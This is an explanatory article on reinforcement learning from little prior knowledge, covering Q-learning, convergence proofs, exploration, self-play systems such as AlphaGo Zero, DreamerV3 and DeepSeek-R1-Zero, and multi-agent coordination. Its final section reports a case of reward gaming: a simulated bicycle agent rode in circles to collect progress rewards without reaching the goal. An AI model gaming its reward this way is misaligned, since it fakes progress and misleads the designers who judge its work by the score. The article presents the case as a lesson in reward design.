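# Reinforcement learning without prior knowledge, and the design of rewards for several agents

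## How does an agent learn from rewards, and what is it given at the start?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. It repeats this many times and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Engineers have used the method to play backgammon and Go, to control robots and traffic signals, and to train language models.

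A reward scores only the action the agent took, so the agent has to try other actions to find out whether they would score higher. In supervised learning, by contrast, a person labels examples with the right answers and the program learns to reproduce them. An advantage of rewards is that the designer doesn't need to know the right answers. For example, someone who can recognise a win at chess can reward one without being able to play well.

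Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, remark that such agents are "typically implemented with no prior knowledge". An agent with nothing at all to start from could not learn, so the phrase should not be taken literally. The mathematics makes it easier to see what the phrase covers.

### States, actions and returns

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the position on a chessboard or the joint angles of a robot arm. At each time step, the agent observes the state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which gives either one action or a probability for each possible action in each state.

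A single reward is a poor measure of a policy, because a good move may pay nothing until much later. The agent therefore aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over time with a discount on the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes on the next step, as 9 if it comes one step later, and as 8.1 one step after that. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 on every step, forever, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

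The standard model that combines these pieces is the Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. For this to hold, the state must include anything from the past that affects what happens next. Suppose a door opens only for an agent that has picked up a key. If the state records only the agent's position, the same action at the door will sometimes work and sometimes fail, depending on whether the agent has picked up the key. Adding "has the key" to the state makes the assumption hold again.

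Every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has at least one optimal policy, meaning a policy that no other beats from any starting state. To find one, it helps to put a number on each action. The Q-value of action a in state s is the return that the agent can expect if it takes a now and follows a given policy afterwards. Write Q\*(s, a) for the Q-value when the later policy is optimal. An agent with a table of Q\* needs no foresight at all, since in each state it can simply take the action with the largest entry. The table also satisfies a useful identity, the Bellman optimality equation (after the mathematician Richard Bellman):

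Q\*(s, a) = the expected value of r + γ maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′)

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A computer can solve these equations directly if T and R are known, but the interesting case is when they are unknown.

### Q-learning, worked by hand

Q-learning estimates Q\* from experience alone. According to Royal Holloway, the University of London college, the algorithm first appeared in Christopher Watkins's PhD thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, and could in principle learn optimal control without modelling the transition probabilities or the expected rewards. The agent keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step it changes a single entry:

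Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The term maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry in the table for the new state, which is the agent's current estimate of the best it can do from there. So r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, and the bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate.

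In a simple example, a corridor has two squares, Far and Near, followed by a goal. The agent starts on Far and can step forward or back (a step back from Far leaves it where it is). Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, one complete run from start to finish. Every other step gives a reward of 0. All entries begin at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. To keep the sums short, we assume the agent happens to step forward every time.

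In the first episode, the step from Far to Near gives no reward, and the table holds only zeros for Near, so the entry for Far stays at 0. The step from Near into the goal gives a reward of 10, so the entry for Near moves halfway from 0 to 10, reaching 5. In the second episode, the step from Far again gives no reward, but Near now has a value of 5. The fresh estimate for Far is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and its entry moves halfway from 0 to 4.5, reaching 2.25. The entry for Near then rises to 7.5. In the third episode, the fresh estimate for Far is 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, and its entry moves halfway from 2.25 to 6.75, reaching 4.5.

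| After episode | Q(Near, forward) | Q(Far, forward) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 9.375 | 6.19 |
| In the limit | 10 | 9 |

The reward travels back one state per episode, so in a corridor of a hundred squares, the entry for the first square would stay at 0 until the hundredth successful run. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, 2013) explains one of the faster variants, which keeps a temporary record of recent states and actions, called an eligibility trace, and gives each of them a shrinking share of any reward that arrives.

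The corridor also shows why rewards are discounted. Under the optimal policy, stepping forward from Near is worth 10, while stepping back and then returning is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Without discounting (γ = 1), both would be worth 10, and an agent that moved back and forth many times before reaching the goal would score as well as one that walked straight there.

### Why the agent must sometimes act against its own estimates

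Suppose Far also has a side door, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The table's entries start at zero, and the agent happens to try the door first, so the door's entry rises to 0.5. An agent that always takes the action with the highest entry (a "greedy" agent) will then always use the door and collect 1 per episode, even though a return of 9 is two steps away.

The usual remedy is the ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, and with probability ε it picks one at random from all of them. At ε = 0.1 the agent on Far, which has three actions, will step forward about once in thirty tries even while the table favours the door. Once exploration has led to the goal, the next step forward from Far raises that entry to 2.25, higher than any value the door can have, and stepping forward becomes the greedy choice. Exploration is wasteful,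 ruinously so in large problems, and it limits performance even in small ones. With ten actions and ε fixed at 0.1, an agent with a perfect table still picks the best action only 91% of the time. Designers therefore tend to lower ε as learning goes on.

Devlin describes optimistic initialisation, a way to explore without random choice, in which every entry starts at the highest possible value. If all entries in the corridor began at 10, one try of the door would pull its entry down to 5.5, and a purely greedy agent would then turn to the other actions. To set the entries at 10, though, somebody has to know that 10 is the most reward the task can give. In Boltzmann exploration, another common rule, the agent chooses each action with a probability that rises with its Q-value.

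Q-learning's update uses the best next action, even when the agent goes on to take a random one. Singh et al. call such algorithms off-policy and point out that they can, at least conceptually, separate exploration from control. On-policy algorithms learn the value of the policy the agent is actually following, including its random steps.

A textbook exercise shows the difference. An agent must cross a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, and ε = 0.1. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so the agent sometimes falls when it takes a random step. SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, settles on a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. If ε shrank gradually to zero, both methods would end up on the shortest path.

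### The convergence theorem

None of this guarantees that the table ever becomes correct. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, supplied the guarantee. They considered a finite Markov decision process with γ below 1 and an agent that stores its Q-values in a look-up table, one separate entry per state and action. They proved that every entry converges to Q\*(s, a) with probability 1, provided that:

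- all rewards stay within some fixed bound;
- every learning rate satisfies 0 ≤ α < 1;
- for each pair of state and action, the learning rates α₁, α₂, α₃, … that the agent uses on successive tries of that pair satisfy Σαᵢ = ∞ and Σαᵢ² < ∞.

The last condition includes the most demanding requirement, that the agent try every action in every state infinitely often, because otherwise the first sum would be finite. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this is strong, but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition. The infinite sum lets the agent correct early entries however wrong they were, while the finite sum of squares ensures that the corrections eventually become small enough for noise to average out. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … satisfies both conditions on the sums.

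A constant α of 0.5 fails the requirement that the squares of the learning rates have a finite sum. It did no harm in the corridor only because nothing there was random. If the goal gave a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability, the entry for Near would move halfway towards one or the other on every visit and never settle at the average, 10.

The proof turns the agent's history into a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate from one step of experience. The cards are stacked in order, with the oldest just above a bottom card that holds the initial Q-values. To play action a in state s, the player goes down from the top to the first card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α, the learning rate on the card. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only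 the cards below it. On tails, the player throws the card away and looks for the next match. If there are no matches left, the player collects the initial Q-value from the bottom card and the game ends.

Watkins and Dayan first show that the best return anyone can expect in this game, starting from the top of a deck of n cards, is exactly the agent's Q-value after n steps. The update rule makes this less mysterious than it sounds, because it can also take the form

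new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′))

The player gets the reward and next state on the top card with probability α, and otherwise faces the deck as it was before that card was added. The result follows by induction on the number of cards.

It remains to show that the game comes to resemble the real environment as the deck grows. Because later rewards are discounted, a limited number of actions determines the value to any chosen accuracy. A player who starts high enough in the deck will almost never reach the old cards near the bottom within that many actions. The conditions on the learning rates ensure that, high in the deck, the coin tosses average over so many real samples that the game's transition probabilities and mean rewards approach the true ones. When these are nearly the same in two processes, any short series of actions has nearly the same value in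 both. So the Q-values, which are the exact optimal values of the game, approach the optimal values of the real process.

Watkins and Dayan sketch how to extend the theorem to γ = 1, as long as every episode is bound to reach an end state. The requirement that values be stored in a look-up table is harder to drop. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the values are stored in other ways, and backgammon, with about 10²⁰ positions, is far too large for a table. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that stores its Q-values in a neural network. It also does not limit how long convergence takes, so learning the correct values could take too long to be practical.

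### What "no prior knowledge" leaves to the designer

Devlin describes the usual starting point, where the agent has no information on how to behave and nobody labels its behaviour as right or wrong. Learning from scratch means starting this way, without demonstrations, hints or a pretrained model. In the corridor, the agent started with only a table of zeros.

But the designer had already made several choices about the corridor task. The state included the agent's position and not, say, the colour of the walls. Choosing what to include matters more in larger problems, because every extra feature multiplies the number of states; ten additional yes-or-no features make the table 1,024 times as large. The designer also chose the actions, and "step forward" makes the task easier. A legged robot whose actions are motor voltages would have to learn to walk before it could find the goal. Finally,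 the designer chose the algorithm, its settings for α, γ and ε, and its initial Q-values.

Finally, there is the reward function, which here is a single reward of 10 at the goal. This is the task reward, which defines what the designer wants the agent to achieve. Even a simple task can have more than one possible task reward. For a cart that must balance a pole, the designer can give a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, or a reward of -1 when it falls, with future rewards discounted. Under either reward, the best policy is to keep the pole up for as long as possible.

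So "no prior knowledge" means no prior knowledge of the solution, not of the problem. The two are hard to separate fully, since a state description that includes the distance to the goal defines the problem but is also close to a hint. Devlin concludes that a designer who understands a task well enough to choose suitable features probably also knows something about how to perform it. Devlin and Kudenko likewise think that most designers have such knowledge, and they propose giving it to the agent through extra rewards, a technique called reward shaping.

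### Several agents at once

When several agents share an environment, the result of one agent's action depends on what the others do. The standard model for this is the stochastic game, a tuple ⟨S, A₁, …, Aₙ, T, R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ for n agents. Each agent i has its own set of actions Aᵢ and reward function Rᵢ, and both the transition probabilities and the rewards depend on the joint action, which is the combination of all the agents' actions. In a warehouse with two delivery robots, for example, the state includes both robots' positions, and whether one robot can enter an aisle depends on whether the other enters it too. A game is fully cooperative if all the reward functions are the same and fully competitive if two agents' rewards always sum to zero, but most situations fall somewhere in between.

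Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied one of the smallest games in which coordination matters. Two agents each choose between two actions. Both receive 10 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. The agents could be two robots that meet head-on in a hallway and must each keep to their own left or right. The game has only one state, so a Q-value is just an estimate of the immediate reward.

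An independent learner treats the other agent as part of the environment. In the hallway it keeps two Q-values, one for left and one for right, and updates them as if it were alone. A joint-action learner observes what the other agent does and keeps four Q-values, one for each combination of the two agents' choices. It also counts the other agent's past choices and, when choosing an action, weights the four values by how often the other agent made each choice.

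The joint-action learner has more information than the independent learner, but Claus and Boutilier found that it did only slightly better. Over 100 trials with Boltzmann exploration, pairs of independent learners quickly learned to coordinate, about half of them on each side of the hallway, and pairs of joint-action learners were a little faster. The difference is small because a joint-action learner averages its four values over its beliefs about the other agent, which gives roughly the same two numbers that an independent learner estimates directly.

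A joint-action learner also needs a much larger table than an independent learner. With ten agents and five actions each, it needs 5¹⁰ entries per state, or nearly ten million, instead of five. Devlin and Kudenko also object that agents with their own motives may not consent to broadcasting their actions.

Independent learning has its own serious theoretical weakness, because each agent's learning changes the values the other is trying to learn. In the hallway, the true value of "left" is 10 times the probability that the other robot goes left. If that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as the other robot learns, the value rises from 5 to 9, although the hallway has not changed. Neither agent faces a fixed Markov decision process, so the theorem of Watkins and Dayan does not apply. Claus and Boutilier point out that each agent is learning in a nonstationary environment, and that convergence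 of the Q-values "is not guaranteed".

It is not even obvious what the agents should converge to, since the best policy for one depends on the policies of the rest. The usual answer comes from game theory. A joint policy, one policy for each agent, is a Nash equilibrium if no single agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Write π\* for the joint policy, πᵢ\* for agent i's part in it, π₋ᵢ\* for everyone else's part and Uᵢ for agent i's expected return. The condition is that

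Uᵢ(πᵢ\*, π₋ᵢ\*) ≥ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ\*)

for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ. In the hallway, "both keep left" is a Nash equilibrium, because a robot that switches to the right on its own turns 10 into 0. "Both keep right" is another. So is the joint policy in which both toss a fair coin: each robot then expects 5 whatever it does, and has nothing to gain from a change.

A Nash equilibrium need not be a good outcome, even when all the agents have the same reward. Claus and Boutilier illustrated this with a second game, in which each agent has three actions. Both agents receive 10 if they both choose their first action or both choose their third, and 2 if they both choose their second. If one chooses the first and the other the third, both receive a penalty, for example −100. For any other combination, they receive 0.

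Early in learning, each agent's partner chooses roughly at random, so the first and third actions each earn (10 + 0 − 100)/3 = −30 on average, while the second earns 2/3. Both agents therefore come to choose the second action, and then neither can gain by switching alone. Claus and Boutilier conclude that with a penalty of −100, convergence to this equilibrium, worth 2, is virtually certain, even though two other equilibria are worth 10. A smaller penalty makes the better equilibria more likely.

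Later work has restored some guarantees for independent learners. In *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel present an algorithm in which agents evaluate policies with a variant of Q-learning on a faster timescale and explore the space of policies on a slower one. Each agent uses only its own actions, its own costs and the state of the whole system. The joint policy provably converges to one that is optimal for the team in teams and games of common interest, where what is best for one agent is best for all.

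## How far can an agent get with no prior knowledge, and at what cost?

The convergence theorem for Q-learning sets no limit on how long learning takes, and even a tiny task can take very long to learn. One example is a task with twenty states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the first state, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The only reward is 1, given for moving forward from the twentieth state, which ends the episode.

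With a table full of zeros, the agent chooses between the two actions at random. It reaches the reward only if it happens to move forward twenty times in a row, which takes 2²⁰ attempts on average, or about a million. With thirty states, it would take about a billion. The agent needs more than one success because one-step Q-learning passes a reward back only one state at a time, as it did in the corridor. After the first success, the table favors moving forward in the twentieth state, but the agent still has to reach that state by chance. That takes about 2¹⁹ more attempts, and the next state back takes about 2¹⁸. Learning the whole chain takes about two million attempts in total.

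### Exploring on purpose

Most of that effort goes into repeating old mistakes. An agent that falls back from the tenth state again chooses actions at random in the first nine, although it has already seen where the forward actions lead.

R-max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, avoids this. The agent keeps a model of where each action leads and what reward it gives. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that in the initial model, every action in every state returns the maximum possible reward. The agent replaces these figures with real observations once it has enough of them. At each step, it follows the best plan according to the model. Untried actions look better than anything else, so the agent heads for the nearest one. The optimistic Q-values that Devlin describes use the same idea, but R-max adds planning.

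Nothing in the chain is random, so the agent learns what an action does by trying it once. To try "back" in the tenth state, it takes nine known steps forward and then the "back" action, which makes ten actions in total. In the worst case, the agent tries all twenty "back" actions before it reaches the end, which takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 actions, and the successful run takes another 20. R-max therefore needs at most 230 actions to reach the reward, while random play needs about two million.

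*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) proves that, in any task without randomness, R-max finds the best policy within S × A × T steps, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the length of an episode. For the chain, with episodes of 20 steps, this limit is 800 steps. As with optimistic Q-values, the designer has to know the largest reward in advance to use R-max.

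Where outcomes are random, an agent can be misled by a run of bad luck, so the guarantee has to be weaker. Its usual form is called PAC-MDP, with PAC standing for "probably approximately correct". As *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) defines it, with probability 1 − δ the agent's policy is within ε of optimal in all but a polynomial number of steps. (This ε is a margin of error, not the exploration rate of the ε-greedy rule.) "Polynomial" means that the number grows like a power of S, A and similar quantities. It doesn't double with every added state, as random play does in the chain. For R-max, *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* gives the bound, leaving out constants and logarithms, as

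S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

A later variant, MoRMax, lowers this bound to SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁶). Delayed Q-learning, which keeps no model, has a bound of SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸).

These formulas are a poor guide to any particular task. For the chain, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the R-max formula gives 800 billion steps, because it has to cover the worst environment of that size. The bounds also depend on the number of states. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the R-max guarantee assumes this number is finite, but a finite number can still be too large to be practical. The bounds also treat all bad steps alike, even though an optimistic robot values an untried step off a roof as highly as any other untried action.

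*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* also compared such bounds with the results of deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks in place of tables, and found that the bounds predicted success poorly. A better predictor was whether the actions that look best under random play are also best under optimal play. In the chain, moving forward does look best under random play, but by such a small margin that the agent needs about a million attempts to detect it. Some much larger tasks are easier for an agent with no prior knowledge.

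### Go without human games

Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many to try every action in each. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017 that learned the game entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training adjusts the network to match the search, which makes the next search stronger. The only reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

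Self-play avoids the problem of the chain. Every game has a winner, however badly both sides play, so even the first random games gave some information about which positions were good.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master was first trained on human games and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would play 219,000 games, so the three-day run amounts to about 22 lifetimes of play.

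The matches show that human games were unnecessary, but it is less clear that they would have done harm. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves, and the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours of training. But that network only imitated people and never improved through self-play. Master learned from human games and then through self-play, but it also used handcrafted features, so we can't attribute its defeat to the human games alone. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, gave a more practical reason to do without human knowledge, which is that for some problems it may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

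The designers did supply the rules of Go, which the search used to work out the position each move would lead to and to score finished games. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value, and they chose a network suited to a 19 × 19 grid. Silver and colleagues list these as the things someone would have to replace to teach the program a different game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports the next step, AlphaZero, which started from the rules alone and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

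MuZero also did without most of the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues presented it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020). The program learned its own model of each game and used it to search for moves. It received the legal moves for the actual position on the board, but not for the positions it reached in its search, and it still matched AlphaZero in all three board games. It also learned 57 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. It played 20 billion frames of each game, more than ten years at normal speed. On a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1, its median score was about 20.

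The median doesn't show that some games ended in complete failure. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) lists MuZero's scores after 200 million frames. In Breakout, where the player earns points from the first bricks on, MuZero scored 799 against a human gamer's 30. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 0 against the gamer's 4,753. The player in that game has to climb down ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key before earning any points, so the game is much like the chain.

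### Diamonds in Minecraft

In Minecraft, a player who wants a diamond has to dig deep underground with an iron pickaxe. The pickaxe requires iron, which requires a furnace and a stone pickaxe, and so on back to the first log. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports the first program to collect diamonds without human data or a curriculum of easier tasks.

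DreamerV3 learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the result of each action. The agent then practises inside this model on imagined sequences of about 15 steps, while a second network estimates the rewards that would come later. This gives the agent more practice from each step in the real game.

All ten DreamerV3 training runs found a diamond within 100 million steps. Three established algorithms (PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow) found none. Each run took nine days on one graphics processor, with 64 copies of the game running at once. At the game's 20 steps per second, 100 million steps is 58 days of play, though Hafner and colleagues put it at about 100 days. Expert players take 20 to 30 minutes, according to Scientific American (2025), but they start with prior knowledge, such as what a tree is. By the end of training, DreamerV3 still obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes, according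 to the 2023 version of the paper.

The agent also had more help than "from scratch" suggests. In each episode it received a reward of 1 for the first log, the first plank and so on through twelve items, ending with the diamond. These rewards split the long task into twelve shorter ones, which a reward for the diamond alone would not have done. Hafner and colleagues call the rewards sparse, which they are compared with a score that changes every second. Potential-based shaping is a more formal way to supply knowledge about intermediate steps without changing which policy is best. The agent also received exact counts of the items it was carrying, so it didn't have to read them off the screen.

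DreamerV3 also had easier actions than a human player. It could craft an item with a single action, and blocks broke faster than in the normal game. Hafner and colleagues explain that an agent with a partly random policy could not feasibly learn to hold a button for hundreds of steps in a row, which is the same problem as in the chain. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT used an ordinary keyboard and mouse. It learned from recordings of human players and needed 720 processors for nine days. Because VPT played a harder version of the game, the difference in hardware doesn't measure the advantage of DreamerV3's method.

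### A learning rule that nobody wrote

People wrote the update rules of all these programs, but in *DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) a machine learns the update rule as well. DiscoRL replaces a formula, such as the one Q-learning uses to change its table, with a separate neural network called the meta-network, which determines how an agent's own network changes after each piece of experience. The meta-network starts out random, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it. Hundreds of agents then train with it in parallel, each in its own environment, while an outer process measures their performance and adjusts the meta-network so that the agents learn better.

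The agents also produce predictions whose meaning the designers did not specify, and the meta-network learns how to use them. Some came to signal large rewards in the near future. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, showed that a rule learned in toy environments could work on Atari games.

Training on the 57 Atari games produced a rule called Disco57. Its average score on those games was 13.86, according to the article in *Nature*, again counting a human player as 1 and leaving out the top and bottom quarters of results. That was better than any rule designed by people, including MuZero's. Finding the rule took about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in all. Disco57 also worked on two sets of games that were not used to find it. Oh and colleagues then added those games to the training and obtained a stronger rule, Disco103, which they tested on further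 unseen games such as NetHack.

An agent that uses Disco103 in a new game starts with random weights and no knowledge of the game, but its learning rule was learned from a great deal of experience elsewhere. The prior knowledge has moved from the task to the learning method, where it replaces the knowledge of human researchers.

### Reasoning without worked examples

Reinforcement learning on language models usually follows a stage in which the model imitates written solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, left that stage out, so nobody showed their model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, how to reason. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, programming and similar subjects. It earned one reward when a program confirmed that the final result was correct and another for putting its reasoning and answer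 in the required format. Training made the answers that scored above their group's average more likely.

Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches.

But the model had prior knowledge, because it started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), mostly written by people. Guo and colleagues say that some web pages in the training data contained answers by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up reasoning from them indirectly. Training the base model took about 2.8 million processor hours, and the reinforcement learning took about 101,000.

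Without pretraining, the model would never have earned its first reward. A model that answers a question correctly 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one correct answer in 16 tries. A model with random weights chooses each token almost at random from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, so it would produce a particular string of ten tokens less than once in 10⁵⁰ tries. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek first trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, on several thousand readable example solutions.

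| Program | Rules | State features | Intermediate rewards | Demonstrations | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | Stones on the board, recent positions, colour to play | None | None | None |
| MuZero | Only the legal moves in the current position | Board or screen image | None in board games; points in Atari | None | None |
| DreamerV3 in Minecraft | No | Screen image, item counts, health | 1 for each of eleven items before the diamond | None | None |
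| Agent using Disco103 | No | Whatever the new game provides | Points, where the game has them | None | None, but a learned update rule |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | No | Text of the question | For the format of the answer | None during reinforcement learning | Yes |

### The dispute over starting from nothing

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that AI should learn mostly from its own experience. They say that good human data is running out, and that an AI can't discover what people don't already know by imitating them. They want agents that keep learning over months or years, with rewards based on measured results in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate, rather than on a human rater's opinion of an answer.

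*The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes a shift that Amii, the Canadian institute that hosted a talk by Sutton on the paper, calls "moving beyond learning solely from human data". Agents can still learn partly from human data. AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems and one of Silver and Sutton's main examples, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more of its own.

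Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, argue against starting every new experiment with random weights. This is impractical for large projects. OpenAI trained its team for the video game Dota 2 over ten months, and carried over the learned weights whenever the engineers changed the program. Researchers with less money can't repeat such training at all, which keeps them from working on the problem. Agarwal and colleagues propose starting a new agent with the policy or data of an older one, and they show gains from this on Atari games, a simulated walking robot and the navigation of stratospheric balloons. The drawback is that a result then depends partly on which older agent the researchers started from, which makes it harder to tell whether one algorithm is better than another.

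These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can reuse earlier computation without using any human data. An agent that started from AlphaGo Zero's weights would save 40 days of training without training on human games. Silver's team used the network from the three-day run to tune the search for the 40-day run.

The main disagreement is whether human data holds an agent back later in training. AlphaGo Zero's victories are the best evidence that it does, but the comparison with Master did not isolate the effect of human data. Nobody can compare language models trained with and without human data, because a model without pretraining would never earn a first reward.

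Learning by trial and error also requires a setting where mistakes are safe and easy to recover from. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which presents DreamerV3's successor Dreamer 4, notes that it is often infeasible to let a half-trained policy control a physical robot, because someone has to keep the robot safe, reset the scene and supply rewards in real time. Dreamer 4 therefore learned the diamond task from a fixed set of recorded play, without interacting with the game during training. This meant it did not learn from scratch, but it used raw mouse and keyboard actions, without the simplified crafting that DreamerV3 had.

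Most developers in 2026, including those who train teams of language-model agents, follow DeepSeek's order of pretraining first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Silver and Sutton have each started a company to take a different approach. Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Investors value it at $5 billion, and its new cofounders include Junhyuk Oh, first author of the DiscoRL paper. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply computing power for what it calls "superlearners" (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*).

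Sutton's company, Oak Lab, instead aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton and his cofounder call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting what it has learned for as long as it runs. If they are right, an agent can't learn all it needs in a simulator like those used to train AlphaGo Zero and DreamerV3. But an agent that learns in the real world can't play 4.9 million games in three days, as AlphaGo Zero did, and its mistakes have real consequences.

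## Why is it hard to write suitable rewards, and harder for several agents?

A reward for success alone matches the goal exactly, but an agent with no prior knowledge may never earn it, as in the chain of twenty states. Rewards for progress, such as those DreamerV3 received for planks and pickaxes, arrive much sooner, but the agent can earn them without succeeding. Both problems arose in an early experiment with a simulated bicycle.

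### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. The agent observed the tilt of the frame, the angle of the handlebars, how fast both were changing and, for the ride, the direction of the goal. A hundred times a second, it chose one of nine actions, each combining a turning force on the handlebars (left, right or none) with a shift of the rider's weight (2 centimetres left or right, or none). Random noise in the rider's position made the bicycle wobble. If the frame tilted more than 12 degrees, the bicycle fell and the attempt ended.

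Balancing was easier to reward than riding to the goal. The agent, which learned with Sarsa(λ), a version of SARSA with eligibility traces, received −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. A beginner falls within seconds, so the agent soon had many falls to learn from. Riding 1,000 metres to the goal at 10 kilometres an hour takes six minutes, or 36,000 decisions. An agent that had only just learned to balance was very unlikely to arrive by chance, so it would have learned almost nothing from a reward for arriving.

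Randløv and Alstrøm therefore rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal. In their first experiments, they did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Suppose the agent earns 1 for each metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings it about 60 metres closer and then takes it back again, so it earns about 60 per lap. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 and ends the ride, so circling earns more from the seventeenth lap on. Strong discounting would favour the straight ride, which earns its reward faster. However, Randløv and Alstrøm noted that circles of a certain radius are very stable on a bicycle, so an agent that could barely steer would find them easily.

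If the agent's reward falls by 1 for each metre it moves away from the goal, a full lap earns a total of zero. Potential-based shaping generalises this fix. Randløv and Alstrøm corrected their reward and also used separate networks for balance and steering, and the agent learned to reach the goal. About twenty years later, other researchers used newer algorithms to train a single agent to balance and steer to the goal without shaping.

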